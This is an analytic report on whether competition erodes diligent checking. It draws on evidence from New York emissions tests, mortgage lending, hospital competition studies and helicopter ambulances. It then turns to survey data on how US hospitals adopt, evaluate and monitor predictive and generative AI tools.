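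Several of Bennett and colleagues' comparisons suggest that competition, rather than better-kept cars or mechanics learning tricks from their neighbours, explains the higher pass rates in areas with many stations. Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and electricity companies, have no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when other stations were nearby. Owners of luxury cars seldom switch stations, and competition made no significant difference to their results.

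The best evidence that competition encourages cheating comes from a rule that is stricter for newer cars. A mechanic can cheat on an emissions test by wiping a car's stored fault codes just beforehand, but this resets some of the car's self-checks. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two self-checks incomplete, and newer cars with only one, so the trick was harder to use on newer cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and that of the newer cars by almost nothing. Better maintenance would not produce such a sharp difference between model years.

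Bennett and colleagues do not claim to have proved causation, because stations choose where to open. The effect is small. They estimate that if no station had had a rival within two blocks, at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure over the four years, which is 0.14% of all tests. Earlier studies, mostly of an older and more easily faked test, estimated that between 20% and 50% of cars that should fail pass by fraud. If the lower figure applied here, about 1.75% of all tests were fraudulent passes, and rivals within two blocks would account for less than a tenth of them. Drivers will travel further than two blocks for a pass, so the true share due to competition is probably larger, but many stations with no close rival presumably cheated too.

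Competition has affected other kinds of checking. Bennett and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn's finding that bond ratings rose after a third rating agency became a serious competitor. Bond issuers pay for their ratings, so their position is much like the drivers'. Bennett and colleagues also cite Snyder's work on liver transplants, which found that centres with competitors admitted patients to intensive care unnecessarily to exaggerate how ill they were and move them up the waiting list.

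### Mortgage lending

In the years before the 2007 financial crisis, US mortgage lenders relaxed their checks on whether applicants were likely to repay, particularly for subprime loans, which go to people with weak credit histories. Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2012), in *Credit booms and lending standards*, studied this change using about 50 million loan applications. They compared areas where demand for loans grew quickly with areas where it grew slowly, and controlled for house prices and for how many loans lenders sold on to investors. In the fast-growing areas, lenders turned down relatively fewer applicants and gave less weight to the size of the loan compared with the applicant's income. The second finding is more direct evidence of weaker checking, because a lower rejection rate could also mean that better applicants were applying.

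Dell'Ariccia and colleagues' evidence about competition is less settled. In a 2008 draft, they reported that the arrival of new, large lenders triggered declines in lending standards. In the summary of a working-paper version, they wrote that new lenders contributed to the decline. In the summary of the published article, they attributed the change to growing demand and did not mention new lenders. Lenders tend to enter places where demand is already growing, so it is hard to separate the effect of new lenders from that of growing demand.

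Economic theory suggests that growth alone could reduce checking. Lenders check applicants partly to avoid people other lenders have rejected. During a boom, many applicants are new to the market, so the rejected ones make up a smaller share and a lender loses less by checking loosely. The 2008 draft also found that standards fell more where lenders sold more of their mortgages to investors. A lender that sells a loan passes on most of the loss if the borrower defaults, so it would have less reason to check carefully even without rivals.

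### Heart attack patients in the US

Studies of hospital competition often use deaths after a heart attack to measure quality. Hospitals record these deaths reliably, and good care can prevent some of them. Patients also usually go to a nearby hospital, so the best hospitals are unlikely to get more than their share of the sickest patients.

Kessler and McClellan (1999), in *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?*, studied elderly Medicare patients outside rural areas who had heart attacks in 1985, 1988, 1991 and 1994. They used distance and the general type of hospital to predict where each patient would go, and calculated market concentration from the predictions. Using patients' actual choices would have been misleading, because a good hospital draws people from further away and so changes the apparent size of its market. They then followed the same postcode areas over time.

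In the 1980s, competition raised the cost of treatment and may have reduced deaths slightly. From 1991 the results were much clearer. Patients in the least competitive quarter of areas were 1.46 percentage points more likely to die within a year than patients in the most competitive quarter, against an average risk of about 33%. Their treatment also cost 8% more. The growth of HMOs, which bargain with hospitals, explains part of the change. If competition had mainly led hospitals to waste money and neglect care, costs and death rates should have been higher in the more competitive areas.

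Other American studies had different results. Gowrisankaran and Town used similar methods in the Los Angeles area and found that Medicare patients with heart attacks or pneumonia were more likely to die where hospitals competed more for Medicare patients. Competition for HMO patients, however, was associated with fewer deaths. Mukamel and colleagues found that market concentration had no effect on deaths from all causes among Medicare patients. The way hospitals are paid may be one reason for the difference. In the standard economic model, a hospital paid a fixed price improves its care to attract patients only if the price is higher than the cost of treating one more patient.

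### Two reforms in England

In the 1990s, English NHS hospitals competed for contracts from local health authorities, mainly on price, and the authorities had little information about quality. Propper, Burgess and Gossage, in *Competition and quality*, found that heart attack patients were more likely to die where hospitals faced more competition. Waiting times were shorter there, and buyers could observe these much more easily than death rates. The researchers concluded that hospitals had let unmeasured aspects of quality decline.

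The second reform fixed prices nationally and, from 2006, required family doctors to offer patients a choice of hospitals. A new booking system showed waiting times, and a website later published death rates. In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2011) compared about 160 hospitals in 2003 and 2007. They reasoned that a right to choose would put pressure on a hospital in Manchester, which has several others nearby, but very little on an isolated one. Like Horn and colleagues' study of surgical robots, the paper uses difference-in-differences.

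After the reform, a hospital whose market was 10% less concentrated had a heart attack death rate 2.46% lower, or about a third of a percentage point, since 13.2% of these patients died. Patients also went home slightly sooner, and hospitals spent no more. The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) reports that the published version found a gap of 2.3 percentage points in heart attack survival between hospitals with the most and the least competition. Gaynor and colleagues found no effect on infections with the drug-resistant bacterium MRSA or on long waits. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011), a parallel study by Zack Cooper and colleagues, also found that heart attack deaths fell faster in more competitive areas.

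The British government was then trying to pass a law that would extend competition in the NHS, and the prime minister cited Cooper's study in support. Allyson Pollock and colleagues attacked the research in the medical journal *The Lancet*. In Queen Mary University of London's *Government claim that patient choice improves healthcare is based on flawed research*, Pollock calls Cooper's study "fundamentally flawed" and says it does not establish any causal link between choice and death rates. One objection was that more hospitals had started using angioplasty, which reopens a blocked artery with a balloon, and that this could explain the fall in deaths. Another was that Cooper's team had not shown that patients were going to different hospitals.

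In *A response to Pollock et al. (2011)*, Bloom, Cooper and colleagues replied that they had controlled for angioplasty and still found a benefit from competition. Hospitals with shorter waits and lower death rates had also attracted more patients after the reform. The economists accepted that price competition in the 1990s had raised death rates, and some of them had helped persuade the government to drop price competition from the new law.

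The reply answers those objections well, but later research has made the finding on heart attacks look fragile. Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, followed 288,279 heart attack patients from 2002 to 2010. They separated types of heart attack, because some are much more dangerous than others, and allowed the effects of age and other characteristics on the risk of death to change over time. After these changes, the reform had no statistically significant effect on deaths from heart attack or stroke. It did reduce deaths after hip fracture by 0.62 percentage points, from an average of 3.5%, though the confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 1.22.

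Hospitals compete for planned operations, not emergencies, and the results for planned operations were worse. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, found that hospitals with more rivals had more emergency readmissions after the reform. For a hospital with an average number of rivals, readmissions rose by 0.57 percentage points from 5.72% after hip replacement, and by 0.30 points from 1.9% after knee replacement. Readmissions after heart bypass surgery did not change. Their rough calculations suggest that hospitals lost more money at the fixed price on each hip or knee replacement than on each bypass, so they had less reason to attract hip and knee patients.

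Readmissions are an imperfect measure of quality, and patients' own reports give a different picture. Yan Feng and colleagues used questionnaires from hip replacement patients and found slightly better results in competitive areas, but the difference was not statistically significant. A commentary from the Health Foundation, a British charity, had earlier judged that competition might bring a marginal benefit at best. That is a fair reading of the English evidence on competition at fixed prices, although planned hip and knee surgery may have become somewhat worse.

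### Helicopter ambulances

The US helicopter ambulance business became crowded after Medicare began phasing in higher payments for many flights in 2002. Between 1999 and 2008 the number of dedicated helicopters rose from about 360 to 677, according to the US Government Accountability Office, while patients carried rose from just over 200,000 a year to about 270,000, so the average helicopter carried over a quarter fewer patients. Operators pay for the helicopter and crew whether or not it flies, but insurers pay only when it carries someone. An operator that refuses a flight because of fog earns nothing, and a competitor may take the job.

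In July 2004, a helicopter picked up a patient near Newberry, South Carolina, after other operators had declined the flight, including one that had set out and turned back because of fog. It hit trees soon after take-off, killing the patient and all three crew members. Nobody had told the pilot about the earlier refusals. The industry uses the term "helicopter shopping" when a dispatcher telephones one operator after another until someone agrees to fly. Drivers looking for a lenient emissions test do something similar, but the dispatcher wants to get a patient to hospital and may not realise that the refusals are a warning.

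The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, counted 55 air ambulance accidents that killed 54 people in the three years from January 2002. It judged that simple measures could have prevented 29 of the accidents. The worst year for air ambulance helicopters was 2008. In 2014 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued stricter rules on weather, required equipment that warns pilots of nearby terrain, and made operators assess the risk before each flight. The assessment must include a procedure for finding out whether another operator has already refused the job.

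That last requirement addresses a danger that exists only with several operators. It is much less certain how many of the crashes competition caused. More helicopters were flying, so more accidents were likely even if each flight was just as safe. The Government Accountability Office pointed out in 2007 that without data on flight hours, nobody could tell whether the industry was becoming more or less dangerous. Many flights took place at night and landed on roadsides, and the old rules were looser when no patient was on board. These risks would have existed even with a single operator. The accident figures also don't allow a comparison between places with many operators and places with few, which Bennett and colleagues could make for emissions tests.

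### Visible quality and fixed prices

The results are easier to reconcile if we consider what customers wanted and what they could see. Drivers in New York wanted a pass whether or not their cars were clean, and the resulting pollution affected everyone who breathed the air. English patients after 2006 wanted good care and had some information about which hospitals provided it. The health authorities of the 1990s presumably wanted good care, but could compare prices and waiting times much more easily than death rates.

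Fixed prices stop a hospital from winning patients by cutting staff and charging less. But they also leave quality as the only way to compete, which helps only if customers prefer the kind of quality that society wants. New York's stations had fixed prices and competed by being lenient. The price also has to cover the cost of good care, or a hospital gains little by attracting patients.

Competition might improve even care that patients cannot judge if it leads to better management throughout the hospital. The studies that found fewer heart attack deaths depend on this idea, because heart attack patients rarely choose their hospital. Bloom and colleagues offer some support for it. They interviewed managers about how their hospitals were run and found better management where there was more competition. To rule out that well-run hospitals simply happened to be in competitive areas, they used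 the fact that politicians resist closing hospitals in closely contested constituencies, which leaves more hospitals open there for reasons unrelated to management.

The evidence on hip patients counts against a general improvement, though. The same departments, and often the same staff, treat hip fractures and carry out planned hip replacements. After the reform, competition was associated with fewer deaths among fracture patients but more readmissions among patients who had planned replacements. Moscelli and colleagues also found that the quality of a hospital's emergency care was only weakly related to the quality of its planned surgery. A hospital that competes successfully on one service may therefore be no more careful with another, or with a piece of software.

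### AI validation in a hospital

Patients have no reason to want a hospital to skip validating an AI tool, so hospitals do not face the direct pressure that New York's stations did. But patients cannot see validation, which puts them closer to the position of the English buyers in the 1990s, and a hospital under pressure may cut validation. That risk should be greater where hospitals compete on price, as they do for contracts with private insurers.

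Published death rates are unlikely to reveal a poorly tested tool, just as a single hospital's results could not have revealed the harm from keyhole hysterectomy. The average English hospital in Gaynor and colleagues' data admitted 361 emergency heart attack patients a year, so a difference of a third of a percentage point in the death rate amounts to about one death a year.

Doctors see the notes that ambient scribes write, so competition among vendors can drive out software that writes obviously bad notes, but not software whose errors are plausible. Billing is closer to the emissions case, because a hospital can gain from an exaggerated note at the insurer's expense. A vendor whose software codes cautiously could lose customers to a less cautious one. The less cautious vendor would be selling leniency, as emissions stations did to drivers, but nobody has shown that this happens. The same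 problem could arise if vendors chose and paid the outside firms that validate their tools, as bond issuers do with rating agencies.

If hospitals had to publish their validation results, patients, referring doctors and insurers could reward those that checked. In the example of two hospitals and a validation, a hospital would then lose less business by validating first, which lowers s. Hospitals would have to publish what they found, such as missed cases and false alarms at the threshold they use, because if they only had to report that a check had taken place, they could do a hasty one.

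Competition had only a modest effect on emissions tests in New York, even where customers wanted leniency. But a station that passed a dirty car was breaking the law, and in 2010 the state audited every station at least once and suspended or revoked 175 licences. A hospital that launches an AI tool without local validation usually breaks no law and faces no such audit. Competition could therefore have a larger effect on hospitals' checking than it had on emissions tests, particularly for tools that attract doctors or patients.

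## Surveys of AI adoption and evaluation in hospitals

US hospitals do not have to publish how they test AI, so researchers survey them. The main source is a yearly survey on information technology by the American Hospital Association (AHA), a trade body. The AHA sends it to the chief executive of every US hospital and asks that whoever knows most about the hospital's technology, usually the chief information officer, complete it. The federal office for health technology policy has worked with the AHA on the survey since 2008, and the office's staff co-wrote three of the studies below.

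Those three studies cover non-federal general hospitals, of which 58% answered in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. Researchers give more weight to replies from types of hospital that reply less often. If only a third of small rural hospitals answered, each answer would count for three hospitals. The weights account for size, ownership, region and similar characteristics, but not for enthusiasm about AI. A hospital that is proud of its AI programme may be more likely to reply than a similar one that has neglected its own, which would make the national picture look better than it is.

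Nobody inspects the hospitals to check their survey answers. In 2024, 55% of hospitals with predictive AI named a senior executive, such as the chief information officer, among those accountable for evaluating it, so many of the people who filled in the survey were describing their own work.

### How fast AI spread

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of hospitals used AI of some kind by 2025. For the first time, more hospitals used generative AI (77%) than predictive AI (69%). The most common use was the ambient scribe, which 73% of hospitals had, while 45% used AI to suggest billing codes, 42% to write messages to patients, and 32% to run a chatbot for patients. Hospitals that reported any use had, on average, 9.4 of the 16 uses on the American Hospital Association's list. These figures count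 a hospital as a user even if only one of its clinics has the tool.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI built into their EHR in 2024. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, because the 77% figure isn't limited to built-in tools. Use of built-in generative AI therefore nearly doubled in a year.

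Hospitals adopted generative AI built into their EHRs somewhat faster than they had planned. In 2024, a further 24.7% said they would start using it within a year. If all of them had done so and no others had, the share in 2025 would have been 56%. The actual share was five points higher. Richwine and colleagues write that adoption far exceeded the projection, but they compare the projection with the 77%, and most of the excess consists of tools outside the EHR, which the 2024 figure left out. Adoption was still remarkably fast. They note that generative AI spread faster than EHRs did between 2011 and 2014, when the federal government paid hospitals large sums to install them.

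Changes in the questionnaire can also create apparent trends where none exist. The reported share of hospitals with predictive AI in their EHR fell from 71% in 2024 to 57% in 2025, but it is unlikely that one in seven hospitals stopped using it. In 2024 hospitals could count an app that the EHR only opened. In 2025 the AHA asked separately about tools integrated into the EHR and tools outside it, so some hospitals probably counted the same software as part of the EHR in 2024 and as outside it in 2025. The researchers also excluded "don't know" answers from the 2024 calculation but counted them as non-use in 2025.

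### How much hospitals check predictive AI

The AHA asks hospitals what share of their predictive models they have evaluated for accuracy and for bias using data from their own hospital or health system. In 2024 it added a question about evaluation or monitoring after launch. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers from hospitals that used predictive AI. The "no models" column below is approximate because it is what remains after subtracting the other answers.

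| Type of check, 2024 | All or most models | Some or few models | No models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 71% | 11% | 3% | 15% |
| **Bias** | 57% | 17% | 5% | 21% |
| **Monitoring after launch** | 58% | 20% | 3% | 18% |

A year earlier, 63% of hospitals had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. The share that evaluated at least a few models barely changed, rising from 80% to 82% for accuracy and from 73% to 74% for bias. The improvement therefore came mainly from hospitals that already evaluated some of their models and began evaluating more. Over the same year, the share of hospitals using predictive AI rose from 66% to 71%, so adoption and evaluation increased together nationally.

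Very few hospitals report checking none of their models, but between 15% and 21% answer "don't know". Some of these respondents may work in a technology department while a clinical team does the evaluation, in which case the hospital checks more than the survey suggests. In other hospitals, nobody may be keeping track. A hospital that cannot tell whether it monitors its models would also struggle to act on a fault, so some of the "don't know" answers can in practice be counted as "no models".

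Much of the confusion in the literature comes from how papers treat these answers. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, states that only 58.1% of hospitals monitored AI after launch in 2024. That figure matches the share that monitored all or most of their models. A reader could easily conclude that the other 42% did no monitoring, although 20% monitored some models and 18% did not know. In total, 79% monitored at least one model.

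The shares also depend on which hospitals are counted. Everson and colleagues used the same 2024 answers as Chang and colleagues but found lower shares checking all or most models, at 65.6% for accuracy, 52.9% for bias and 53.3% for monitoring. They included hospitals whose predictive models were all outside the EHR, which Chang and colleagues left out, and those hospitals seem to have checked very little. For 2023, the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* summarises an analysis in which 61% of hospitals with predictive models tested them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias. These shares are close to that year's federal figures for all or most models and well below the federal figures for any model.

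None of these numbers distinguish thorough evaluations from cursory ones. Mass General Brigham ran Epic's new sepsis model silently for more than five months before clinicians saw a score, but a hospital that compared a few dozen alerts with patients' charts could give the AHA the same answer. The survey's wording also allows hospitals to count an evaluation done elsewhere in their chain, even though the right threshold for a sepsis alert can differ greatly between hospitals. Except in the question on monitoring, hospitals do not have to say whether they evaluated a tool before or after they began using it in patient care.

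Hospitals with more resources were more likely to evaluate and monitor their models. In 2024, 76% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. The figures were 62% and 31% for bias, and 62% and 38% for monitoring. The gap in accuracy evaluation had widened since 2023, when the figures were 66% and 44%.

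Critical access hospitals provide indirect evidence about the effect of competition. These are small, mostly rural hospitals, which Chang and colleagues define as having fewer than 25 beds and being at least 35 miles from the next general hospital, so they have about as little local competition as a hospital can have. Yet 59% of them had evaluated most of their models for accuracy and 47% monitored them, compared with 74% and 61% of other hospitals. Lack of staff and money probably explains the difference. Still, a lack of rivals is far from enough to make a hospital careful, and a large part of the neglect in US hospitals would remain if competition disappeared.

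When asked who was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, three-quarters of hospitals named more than one person or group, and a quarter named four. The most common answer was a committee dedicated to predictive models (66%), followed by the heads of departments (60%). Only 3% named nobody. These answers suggest clearer accountability than Owens and colleagues found in interviews, where responsibility for monitoring was unclear. Both findings could be accurate, since four accountable groups may each assume that another is monitoring the model.

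### Checks on generative AI

The figures above concern predictive AI, but most of the recent growth has been in generative AI, and the questions about evaluating it are newer. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) asked hospitals what share of their generative tools they had evaluated for accuracy, evaluated for bias, and evaluated or monitored after launch. The main published analyses of the survey cover which hospitals use AI and for what, not the answers to these questions. There is therefore a national count of hospitals that had an AI scribe, but no matching figure for how many had tested one.

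When results for generative AI do appear, they will be hard to compare with those for predictive AI. The questionnaire gives sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy for predictive models, but "usefulness of generated text" for generative AI. A hospital could reasonably answer that it had evaluated its AI scribe because doctors said in a survey that they liked the notes, even if nobody had compared a note with a recording of the visit.

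The American Hospital Association (2026) has kept the question in its latest questionnaire and made two useful changes. It now asks hospitals that use AI to predict patients' risks whether a sepsis algorithm is in routine use rather than in a pilot, with similar questions about tools that flag falls, bleeding in the brain and collapsed lungs. It also asks for the first time about agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as scheduling appointments. It has not added separate questions about evaluating these agents, which is a gap because an evaluation of an agent's written output would not cover the actions it takes.

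### Whether early adopters check less

Everson and colleagues came closest to testing whether hospitals that adopt AI sooner also check their models less. They divided hospitals into early adopters, which already used generative AI in their EHR in 2024, fast followers, which planned to do so within a year, and delayed adopters, which planned to start later, had no plans or gave no answer. They counted how many of three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring) each hospital performed on most or all of its predictive models. The table gives unadjusted results for hospitals with predictive AI.

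| Checks on most or all predictive models | Early adopters | Fast followers | Delayed adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| **One** | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| **Two** | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| **All three** | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The share of early adopters is highest among hospitals that did one check and lowest among those that did none, so early adoption does not simply go together with doing fewer checks.

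Everson and colleagues compared early adopters with fast followers, adjusting for size, ownership, EHR vendor and other characteristics. Hospitals that did all three checks were 12.1 percentage points less likely to be early adopters than those that did one, with a confidence interval from 4.5 to 19.6. Hospitals that did none were also less likely to be early adopters than those that did one. The researchers suggest that some fast followers had little experience of evaluating AI, while others could have adopted earlier but wanted more evidence.

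The finding about careful hospitals is consistent with thorough checking taking time. A hospital used to testing every model would presumably want to test a scribe too, and might start using one a year later. Even so, 80% of the hospitals doing all three checks already used generative AI or planned to within a year, compared with 48% of those doing none.

Several features of the data weaken the link. The hospitals reported checks on predictive AI, not on the generative tools whose adoption the study measured. An early adopter that checked its sepsis models incompletely may have tested its AI scribe thoroughly, or the reverse. The comparison group is also small, because only about one in ten hospitals with predictive AI did exactly one of the three checks, while almost half did all three. The "none" category also includes hospitals that checked some of their models but not most of them.

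Hospitals in the same chain may also give the same answers. Only 6.5% of for-profit hospitals were early adopters, but 51% were fast followers. They reported the most checking of any group, with 83% evaluating all or most of their models for accuracy and the same share doing so for bias. Large companies own many of these hospitals, so a single decision at head office could produce hundreds of matching replies. Everson and colleagues adjusted for ownership, which deals with part of this problem, but they describe no adjustment for hospitals in one chain answering alike. The 12.1 points may therefore be less certain than the confidence interval implies.

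Even if careful hospitals do adopt AI later, competition may not be the reason. The survey had no questions about competitors. Everson and colleagues suggest that hospitals adopted generative AI so quickly because they hoped to reduce clinician burnout and see more patients, and because organisations imitate one another. Imitation would resemble an adoption race, but they offer it as a likely cause and did not measure it.

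### Market concentration

Chen and Yan (2026), in *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, measured competition. They combined the 2025 survey with each hospital's inpatient admissions and calculated market concentration (HHI) for the same kind of region that Horn and colleagues used in their study of surgical robots. They classed regions with an HHI below 1,000 as having low concentration, which means strong competition, and those above 1,800 as having high concentration. They expected hospitals in concentrated markets to use less AI because they had less competitive pressure to invest.

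There was no consistent link between market concentration and hospitals' use of AI. After adjustment, the share of hospitals using any generative AI was 0.2 percentage points higher in the most concentrated markets than in the least concentrated, with a confidence interval from 4.9 points lower to 5.2 points higher. Any increase in that share by 2025 due to competition was probably no larger than about five points. Use of predictive AI was not significantly linked with concentration either.

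The one positive result went against their expectation. Hospitals in highly concentrated markets were 6.7 percentage points more likely to use generative AI both inside and outside the EHR (confidence interval 0.2 to 13.2). This was one of the study's main measures, but a peculiar one, because a hospital that uses an AI scribe in every clinic counts as a non-user if it uses the scribe only inside the EHR. Hospitals in moderately concentrated markets had tools from both their EHR vendor and another source for slightly fewer generative uses.

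Neither result deserves much weight. Chen and Yan studied five outcomes, each with a strict and a loose definition, and compared two levels of concentration with the lowest, which makes 20 adjusted comparisons. If concentration made no difference, about one of the 20 would still look statistically significant by chance. Two were significant, both only just, and neither remained so under the looser definitions.

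Before adjustment, hospitals in highly concentrated markets were less likely to use traditional statistical models and had fewer generative uses with tools from both sources. When Chen and Yan adjusted for the hospitals' other characteristics, both gaps shrank and were no longer statistically significant, much as the evidence for a medical arms race weakened when Dranove and colleagues adjusted for market size. Belonging to a larger hospital system was the best predictor of AI use. System members were 31 to 40 percentage points more likely to use each type of AI in both settings. Hospitals in accountable care organisations, groups of providers that share responsibility for the cost and quality of patients' care, were 18 to 22 percentage points more likely to do so.

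The measure of competition has faults that could hide a real effect. Chen and Yan counted hospitals with the same owner as separate competitors. A region with twelve equal hospitals therefore has an HHI of about 830 and counts as competitive, even if two companies own six hospitals each and the index should be 5,000. The index is also based on inpatient admissions, but scribes are mostly used in clinics, where hospitals compete for outpatients and doctors. Chen and Yan did not adjust for the EHR vendor, which strongly influences AI use.

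By 2025, about 80% of the hospitals in the sample used generative AI. Rivalry might have led some of them to start in 2023 instead of 2025, but a survey of which hospitals had AI in 2025 would not detect this. The studies of surgical robots had the advantage of observing purchases over many years.

Most importantly for the question of diligence, Chen and Yan examined whether hospitals used AI, but not whether they checked it. The AHA asks the same hospitals about both. A researcher could therefore compare the share of models that hospitals evaluate in competitive and concentrated markets, adjusting for hospital size, vendor and membership of a system. Neither Chen and Yan nor the three federal studies did so. This comparison would still rely on hospitals' own accounts, but it would come closer than existing survey research to testing whether competition reduces checking.

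### Private equity owners

Private equity firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and usually aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. They might therefore push hospitals towards AI faster than other owners. Friebel, Arnold and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals*, using the AHA's general annual survey for 2024, which is separate from the technology survey. After adjustment, 33.3% of hospitals owned by private equity had adopted AI, compared with 8.8% of other for-profit hospitals and 32.4% of not-for-profit hospitals (including government hospitals).

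These levels are far below the 71% of hospitals that used predictive AI in the same year, according to the technology survey. Both sets of figures can be right, because Friebel and colleagues counted only hospitals that had fully integrated AI in at least one area of their work, and excluded those still piloting it or expanding its use.

Private equity hospitals had not adopted AI more than not-for-profits, so the study provides no evidence that seeking quick returns speeds adoption in general. The gap between private equity and other for-profit hospitals is large but uncertain. Only 31% of private equity hospitals and 25% of other for-profits answered the questions on AI, compared with 58% of not-for-profits, and the 70 private equity hospitals that answered belonged to just 23 health systems. When Friebel and colleagues allowed for regional differences and for hospitals in the same system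 behaving alike, the gap was 19.6 points and no longer statistically significant. They did not study evaluation.

Among hospitals that answered the study's question about what they find difficult, 71% of not-for-profits reported problems with regulation and safety, compared with 50% of those owned by private equity. A hospital may report more problems because it has looked harder for them or got further with AI, so the gap does not necessarily mean that private equity cares less about safety. Friebel and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions from this question because so many hospitals skipped it.

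### The influence of the software vendor

A hospital's EHR vendor predicts AI adoption better than competition or private ownership does. In 2025, hospitals that used Epic were about 20 percentage points more likely to have each of predictive and generative AI than similar hospitals with other vendors. Epic supplied just over half of the hospitals in the survey. In 2024, 49% of Epic hospitals were early adopters of generative AI, compared with 16% of those using Oracle and 14% of those using Meditech, Epic's largest rivals.

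A vendor can speed adoption by adding a tool to software that staff already use. Among hospitals that had generative AI in 2024 or planned to within a year, those with predictive AI from their EHR vendor were 22.4 percentage points more likely to have started already than those with predictive models only from other sources. That gap is nearly twice the gap between hospitals that did all three checks and those that did one. In 2025, hospitals that bought AI from their EHR vendor also used AI for about 2.5 more purposes than those that did not.

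Hospitals' reliance on their EHR vendor for AI varies with the task. Of the hospitals that used AI to write messages to patients, 77% got it solely from their EHR vendor, whereas 83% of those with a chatbot for patients got it solely from other sources. Overall, 85% of hospitals with generative AI had at least one tool from an outside company, and 61% had one from their EHR vendor. Hospitals therefore had more choice of supplier for generative AI than for predictive AI, for which 74% used models from their EHR vendor and 68% used models from an outside company.

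Such strong vendor influence makes it hard to tell from timing alone whether hospitals are racing to adopt AI, because Epic's customers can get a new tool at the same time. A hospital that only has to switch on a feature in its EHR may also see less need to evaluate it formally.

Epic hospitals, which as a group adopted AI soonest, also checked their predictive models most. In 2024, 80% of them evaluated all or most of their predictive models for accuracy, compared with 52% of hospitals with other vendors. The Epic figure had risen 11 percentage points since 2023, while the figure for other hospitals had not risen. Chang and colleagues did not adjust these figures, and Epic's customers tend to be larger and to belong to hospital systems, so their staff may explain the difference.

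That seems to conflict with Everson and colleagues' finding that hospitals doing all three checks started later. Both can be true if money and staff let a hospital adopt sooner and check more. Among hospitals with similar resources, those that insist on checking everything could still be slower to adopt. Everson and colleagues worry most about hospitals that got generative AI early through their vendor but could not evaluate it. At these hospitals, the vendor's own testing may be patients' main protection.

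### Pressure and restraint among hospital leaders

Interviews with executives can reveal motives that a tick-box survey cannot record, but they are a much weaker guide to how common those motives are. Dyrda (2026) reports in *Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren’t sold*, an article for the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review, that chief medical and nursing officers at large health systems think spending on AI is outpacing strategic discipline, and that the gap is growing. In a companion article, *5 self-inflicted AI wounds health systems make* (2026), clinical leaders describe recurring failures of AI strategy that they believe endanger patients.

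These complaints come from senior people inside the hospitals who have no obvious reason to exaggerate, so they are evidence that some hospitals buy AI faster than their own clinicians think wise. They do not establish that rivalry is the cause. Peer adoption, which Frost and colleagues wanted to resist at McLeod Health, is one possible pressure, but boards may also want savings, vendors may press for quick decisions, and doctors tired of paperwork may ask for AI scribes.

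Other leaders describe limiting their use of AI. In *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026), technology chiefs at Mass General Brigham and Reid Health explain which uses they still refuse to allow. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that a senior executive at Banner Health worries that AI may be eroding doctors' skills unnoticed. The executive also described how Banner scrutinises each tool before trainees can use it. Hospitals that compete for patients can evidently still refuse a tool. But executives who speak to a trade publication have good reason to present themselves as careful, and hospitals that refuse nothing are unlikely to volunteer for articles like these.

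Some hospitals try to be both quick and careful by sorting AI tools by risk. In *The AI and data rules CIOs won't leave behind in 2026*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, Robert Eardley, the chief information officer of University Hospitals in Cleveland, said his system was creating several tiers of approval so that lower-risk uses could move ahead quickly. This is a sensible use of limited staff time, and it would let a hospital keep pace with its rivals while still checking the tools most likely to hurt someone.

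In a tiered system, the result depends on how a hospital ranks each tool's risk. Richwine and colleagues think that generative AI spread so widely partly because hospitals regarded its administrative uses as low-risk. An AI scribe looks like a paperwork tool and could easily qualify for the fast route, even though errors in its notes can be hard to spot.

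## AI deployers in insurance, finance, software and defence

The surveys of US hospitals recorded how much hospitals checked their AI but not how hard they competed. Records from other sectors have different gaps. Insurance regulators have asked which insurers use AI, a software company let researchers study more than two years of changes to its code, and the head of the US Defense Department has described his attitude to risk in writing. Only the defence case has a first-hand source that connects a race with a decision to accept more risk.

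### Insurers and hospitals

US health insurers decide whether to cover a treatment before it happens (prior authorisation) and how much of the bill to pay afterwards (claims adjudication). *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance*, a brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, cites a 2024 survey by the association of US state insurance regulators in which 37% of large health insurers said they used AI for prior authorisation and 44% for adjudication. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* cites a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states, which found that 84% used AI or machine learning for some purpose.

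Hospitals also use AI, to write the notes that support a bill, choose billing codes and check a patient's coverage. Hospitals and insurers accuse each other; the insurers Centene and Elevance Health have complained of "aggressive coding" by hospitals, and Sachin Jain, who runs the insurer SCAN Group, says that "the bots battling the bots is a real thing", according to Becker’s *Where payers stand in the ‘AI arms race’ with providers*.

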